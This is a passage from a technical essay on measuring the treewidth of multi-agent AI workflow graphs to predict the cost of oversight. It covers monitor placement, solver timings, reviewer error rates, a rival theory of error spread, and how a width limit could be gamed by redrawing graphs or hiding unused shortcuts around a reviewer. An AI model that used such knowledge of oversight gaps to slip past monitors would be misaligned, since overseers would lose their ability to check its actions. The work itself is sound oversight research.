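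A graph with four independent cycles has a width of at most 3. Removing a vertex with one neighbour, or replacing a vertex with two neighbours by an edge between those neighbours, never lowers a width above 2, so both steps can be repeated until neither applies. If any edges are left, each vertex has at least three neighbours, which with four independent cycles is possible only for graphs with at most six vertices and nine edges. With five vertices or fewer, there are too few edges for a complete graph on five vertices, so the width is at most 3. With six, every vertex has exactly three neighbours. Eliminating one of them leaves six edges and adds at most three, so the other five vertices share at most nine edges, one fewer than in a complete graph, and the width is again at most 3.

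An average benchmark workflow has only one independent cycle if it is connected, so its width is at most 2. The averages by framework range from about 0.5 cycles for CrewAI to 1.5 for Google ADK, though the frameworks' drawing conventions may explain some of the difference.

These graphs are too small and sparse to test the prediction, because even the largest has only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible markings, few enough to try them all whatever its width. Xavier and colleagues plan to study workflows from public GitHub repositories, which would be a better source. Much larger systems exist, such as Anthropic's 1,000-agent run, but one system is not enough to test the prediction, and the width of this one is 1, 3 or 999 depending on how its graph is drawn.

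### Narrow programs and wide networks

Computer programs have small widths in practice as well as in theory. The Java methods had an average width of at most 2.7. *The treewidth of smart contracts* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and Goharshady, 2019) measured 36,764 programs from the Ethereum blockchain and found an average width of at most 3.35 within procedures and 3.65 when the graph included calls between them. *The Bounded Pathwidth of Control-Flow Graphs* (Conrado, Goharshady and Lam, 2023) found that the pathwidth of real control-flow graphs is nearly always equal to the treewidth or one more.

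Those graphs represent control flow, but information-flow checks are closer to data-dependence analysis, which traces how one value in a program affects another. *Optimal Dyck Reachability for Data-Dependence and Alias Analysis* (2019) reports that many real benchmarks for this analysis also have small, constant treewidth.

Networks that nobody designed as a whole are much wider. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, estimated the widths of 25 data sets. Exact widths were out of reach, so they computed lower and upper bounds, allowing at least two weeks for each data set. Six of them show the range:

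| Network | Vertices | Edges | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal family trees | 3,007 | 4,862 | 11 to 24 |
| US power grid | 4,941 | 6,594 | 10 to 18 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 88,234 | 142 to 247 |
| Enron emails | 36,692 | 183,831 | 257 to 1,989 |
| Mathematicians and their advisers | 101,898 | 105,131 | 56 to 515 |
| Texas roads | 1,379,917 | 1,921,660 | 5 to 189 |

The Texas road network has nearly 38 times as many vertices as the Enron network but a smaller width, so width doesn't simply measure size. Hierarchies can also have a large width. The network of mathematicians has barely more edges than vertices, yet its width is at least 56. Maniu and colleagues attribute the surprisingly high widths of the two family trees, one academic and one royal, to structures such as communities of scientists and marriages between cousins. A delegation graph could similarly become wide if many agents took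 tasks from more than one lead.

Database queries, by contrast, are extremely narrow. Maniu and colleagues cite a study of more than 15 million logged queries in which the vast majority had width 1 and only one had width 3.

One possible explanation is that a person writes a program or a query as a whole, usually in a language that encourages nesting, while a social network grows as thousands of people add links independently. A workflow that a developer declares in advance would then resemble a program, and the record of who messaged whom in a large team of agents might look more like Enron's email. If this guess is right, a system's declared graph will often be much narrower than the graph built from its logs.

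A large width can also come from a small part of the graph. Many networks have a dense core surrounded by a tree-like fringe. When Maniu and colleagues removed the narrow parts of the road and transport networks, the remaining core was sometimes 10% of the original size. An overseer could use tables on the fringe and a general-purpose solver on the core, so the size of the core may predict how much work oversight takes better than the width of the whole graph does.

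Even among narrow graphs, computation time depends on more than width. Cai and colleagues' method for removing redundant calculations from programs, which follows the program's own blocks, was about five times as fast as the best method based on treewidth.

### Running times in a database tool

The most direct measurements of width against running time come from ProvSQL, an extension to the database system PostgreSQL that can compute the probability of a query's answer when the data are uncertain. It turns the query into a circuit of logical operations, called gates, and tries to build a tree decomposition of the circuit. At a width of about 10 it gives up and uses another method, such as the general-purpose program d4. A design document for the tool, ProvSQL's *Exploiting bounded-treewidth data*, compares the two methods on artificial circuits:

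| Width | Gates | Tree decomposition | d4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 361 | 21 ms | 82 ms |
| 6 | 477 | 93 ms | 432 ms |
| 8 | 586 | 669 ms | 967 ms |
| 9 | 661 | 2,404 ms | 903 ms |
| 10 | 661 | gives up | 1,490 ms |
| 14 | 961 | gives up | 11,855 ms |

If time is proportional to the number of gates at a given width, each extra unit of width multiplied the decomposition method's time by about 2.3, close to the factor of 2 in the theory. The time for d4 grew by a factor of about 1.5 per unit, even though d4 does not use ProvSQL's tree decomposition. Width therefore seems to predict the running time of a general-purpose solver as well, at least on this one family of circuits. The document recommends estimating the width first and switching methods at a width of about 8.

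It is easy to measure the width of the wrong graph. Suppose the data form a star with $n$ edges, which has width 1, and the query asks whether at least two edges are present. ProvSQL lists every pair of edges, and the resulting circuit has width $n$. A circuit that counts the edges one at a time and stops at two would have width of about 3. In this example, the amount of computation depends on the width of the circuit the solver receives, which the width of the data does not predict.

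### People and language models as reviewers

Width might also predict how often human reviewers make mistakes. *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems* (Reichman, Lieder and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people find problems easier when the underlying graph is more like a tree. Participants saw 24 activities and 24 goals, and each activity achieved four goals. The researchers made 20 graphs, all with 48 vertices and 96 edges but with widths from 5 to 14, and randomly assigned each participant to one of them.

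In the first experiment, participants had to achieve every goal with as few activities as possible. In the second, they had to achieve as many goals as possible with five activities. The third repeated the first task with realistic goals, such as getting in shape, and listed each activity's goals in words instead of drawing lines.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
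| People recruited | 655 | 545 | 600 |
| Correlation of width with share finding a best answer | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.76 |
| Correlation of width with average quality of answers | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.60 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant except the −0.44, which narrowly misses the usual threshold. In the first experiment, more than 90% of participants found a best answer on the graph of width 5, compared with about 30% at width 14. But width was not significantly linked to the time people took in any of the experiments, and in the first two, people did not rate the wider problems as significantly harder. If reviewers behave the same way, a manager could not identify the error-prone cases by looking for slow reviews or complaints.

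Other features of the graphs predicted results about as well as width. In the first experiment, the average distance between vertices had a correlation of 0.65 with success, slightly stronger than width's. In the second, the number of ways to build up a best answer one activity at a time had a correlation of 0.73. This measure's correlation with the quality of answers reversed sign in the third experiment, while width's correlation kept the same sign throughout. With only 20 graphs, the experiments cannot show that width itself caused the errors.

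Monitor placement closely resembles the first task. Agents correspond to activities and links correspond to goals, because monitoring an agent covers all of its links. The graph of activities and goals is then the workflow graph with an extra vertex in the middle of each link, which doesn't change its width. But only two agents can cover each link, while four activities could achieve each goal in the experiments.

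Most reviewing is less like the experimental task, because a person who reads a draft has to judge whether it is accurate and authorized, rather than pick a small set from a list. An office can also use a solver to place monitors, and the solver would handle 48 vertices easily. The experiments are therefore most relevant when people plan oversight by hand, and even then they don't cover widths below 5, where all of Xavier and colleagues' case studies lie. Reichman and colleagues are less confident that width matters for tasks with fast algorithms, such as tracing a path.

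There is also a little evidence about language models. In *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models logic puzzles written as stories and measured the width of each puzzle's constraint graph. The models tended to fail when the width and the number of bags were both large. But a puzzle with many large bags is also a big puzzle, so size could explain much of this pattern.

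Their other result is more useful. When a model's partial answer broke a condition, they showed it the conditions from the relevant bag instead of the whole puzzle. The share of puzzles solved rose from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. An overseer who uses a language model to review a workflow could show the model one bag at a time, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

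### A rival theory based on how errors spread

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) also uses the shape of a workflow to predict how much oversight it needs, but it measures oversight in human review rather than computation. In this theory, the quality of an agent's work is its skill multiplied by the quality of its input. Errors therefore accumulate along a chain, and a mistake by an agent that feeds many others reaches all of them. If two branches start from one source and later rejoin, their errors are correlated. In a simulation, quality where they rejoined dropped by 29% when the shared source failed, though the average over all cases hardly changed.

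The theory combines these effects into a formula for how long a workflow can run before a person has to intervene:

$$T = \frac{C - p - \lambda H}{\mu}.$$

Here $C$ is the best quality the workflow can achieve, $p$ is the quality required, and $\mu$ is how fast quality declines. $H$ measures in bits how unpredictable the agents' routes, tool calls and timing are, and $\lambda$ is the quality lost per bit. For a reconstructed software-delivery workflow, Azevedo estimates $C = 0.86$, $p = 0.75$, $\lambda H = 0.046$ and $\mu = 0.012$, so a person should intervene about every 5.3 units of time.

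Width and this theory can rank the same workflows in opposite orders. If a lead agent sends each task to one of eight workers with equal probability, the graph is a star of width 1, but the choice adds three bits to $H$. Ten agents that speak in a fixed order and all read the whole conversation have a data-flow graph of width 9, but their routing adds nothing to $H$. A chain of 20 agents also has width 1, so almost any check on its graph is fast, but if each agent gets 95% of its work right and nobody corrects the rest, only 36% of the final outputs are correct.

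Both theories could be right about their own kind of cost, and Azevedo describes checks of the workflow graph as complementary. They conflict when someone uses width to predict the total cost of oversight, including reviewers' time. No one has yet tested either theory on real workflows. Azevedo's simulations use the theory's own assumptions, including that agents fail independently and do not adapt to being reviewed. Even so, the formula overestimated the time between interventions by about 20%. The penalty for unpredictability is also only an approximation, valid near one way of operating.

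### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would need a few hundred real workflows, preferably with at least 100 vertices each, and the logs of their runs. The number of workflows matters more than the number of reviewers. With 20 graphs, as in the experiments by Reichman and colleagues, only correlations stronger than about 0.44 are statistically significant. The threshold falls to about 0.14 with 200 graphs.

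For each workflow, the researchers should measure several graphs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that 15 of the 38 studies it covers check plans before execution, and most of these need a finite graph specified in advance, so the declared graph is the natural one for such checks. From the logs, the researchers can build a graph of which agents actually communicated with which, and another of the run over time. *QueenBee* (2026), a system that redesigns how agents communicate, builds the last kind by drawing each agent once per round of messages.

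The study should include several checks from each complexity group, because the theory predicts a different pattern for each:

| Group | Examples | What should predict solver time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast on every graph | human gate, reachability from private data | number of vertices and edges |
| Fast when width is small | monitor placement, compatible configurations, exact probability of a leak | width |
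| Hard even when width is small | assigning steps that each have their own list of agents, blocking many forbidden pairs, joint states of agents with memory | number of steps, size of the policy, number of joint states |

For the middle group, the theory also predicts the size of the effect. With the table method, each extra unit of width should roughly double the time needed for monitor placement. If each agent has 20 possible configurations, each extra unit should multiply the time for the configuration check by up to 20. A general-purpose solver might show a weaker effect or none, so the study should run both the solver and the table method, with a time limit. It should also record the width of the problem as the solver receives it, for the reason shown in the ProvSQL example.

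To measure reviewer error, the researchers could plant known faults in the workflows and count the faults people miss and the false alarms they raise. They should also log the agents' errors both before and after review, because the errors left after review don't show how much correction improved the results. In Azevedo's software-delivery example, the agent that reviewed code was right 62% of the time on its own and 90% after correction.

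The main statistical question is whether adding width improves predictions that already use size, density, step count, policy size and the number of joint states. The comparison should also include average distance and Azevedo's $H$. The researchers should test the predictions on workflows from developers whose work they did not use to fit the model, since one team's habits could make width look more informative than it is.

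Random graphs with the same numbers of vertices and edges would help to separate width from size and density. Completely random ones are a poor match because, in simulations by Maniu and colleagues with 10,000 vertices, they became wide soon after the average number of neighbours passed one. Reichman and colleagues used a better method, which starts from a narrow graph and repeatedly picks two edges and reconnects their four ends differently. These swaps gradually raise the width while every vertex keeps its number of neighbours. They also tend to shorten the distances between vertices, which is another reason to include distance as a predictor. Shuffled workflows would make little sense as office procedures, so they suit solvers better than human reviewers.

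The study might find that nearly all real workflows have width 3 or less. Width would then vary too little to be useful for ranking them. That result would still be good for overseers, because every check in the middle group would be feasible.

### What happens if width becomes a target

If a regulator or a company approved only workflows below a certain width, developers could meet the limit by redrawing the graph, without making the workflow easier to oversee. Suppose 100 agents that all message each other sit between an inbox and a send tool. The graph has width 99. If the developer draws the whole team as a single "research" step, the graph becomes a path of three vertices with width 1, but the agents behave as before. Drawing the entire workflow as one vertex would give width 0.

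The tools make this easy, even by accident, because Xavier and colleagues' definition includes a type of vertex that represents a whole subgraph. Developers who draw their systems in detail would get worse scores than those who don't.

A target could also encourage changes that are real but harmful. The expanded office, in which the bug agent and the reviewer can read customer records, has width 3. Removing the human reviewer would lower the width to 2.

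The overseer can prevent some of this by fixing the drawing rules before anyone measures a workflow and requiring a separate vertex for every agent, tool and store. Reporting the number of agents and tools next to the width would make a suspiciously simple drawing easier to spot. The overseer can also compare the drawing with the logs. If two agents exchanged a message but the drawing has no path between them, the drawing is missing a link. Logs show only the links agents have used, though, so an unused shortcut around the reviewer would stay hidden until an agent took it.
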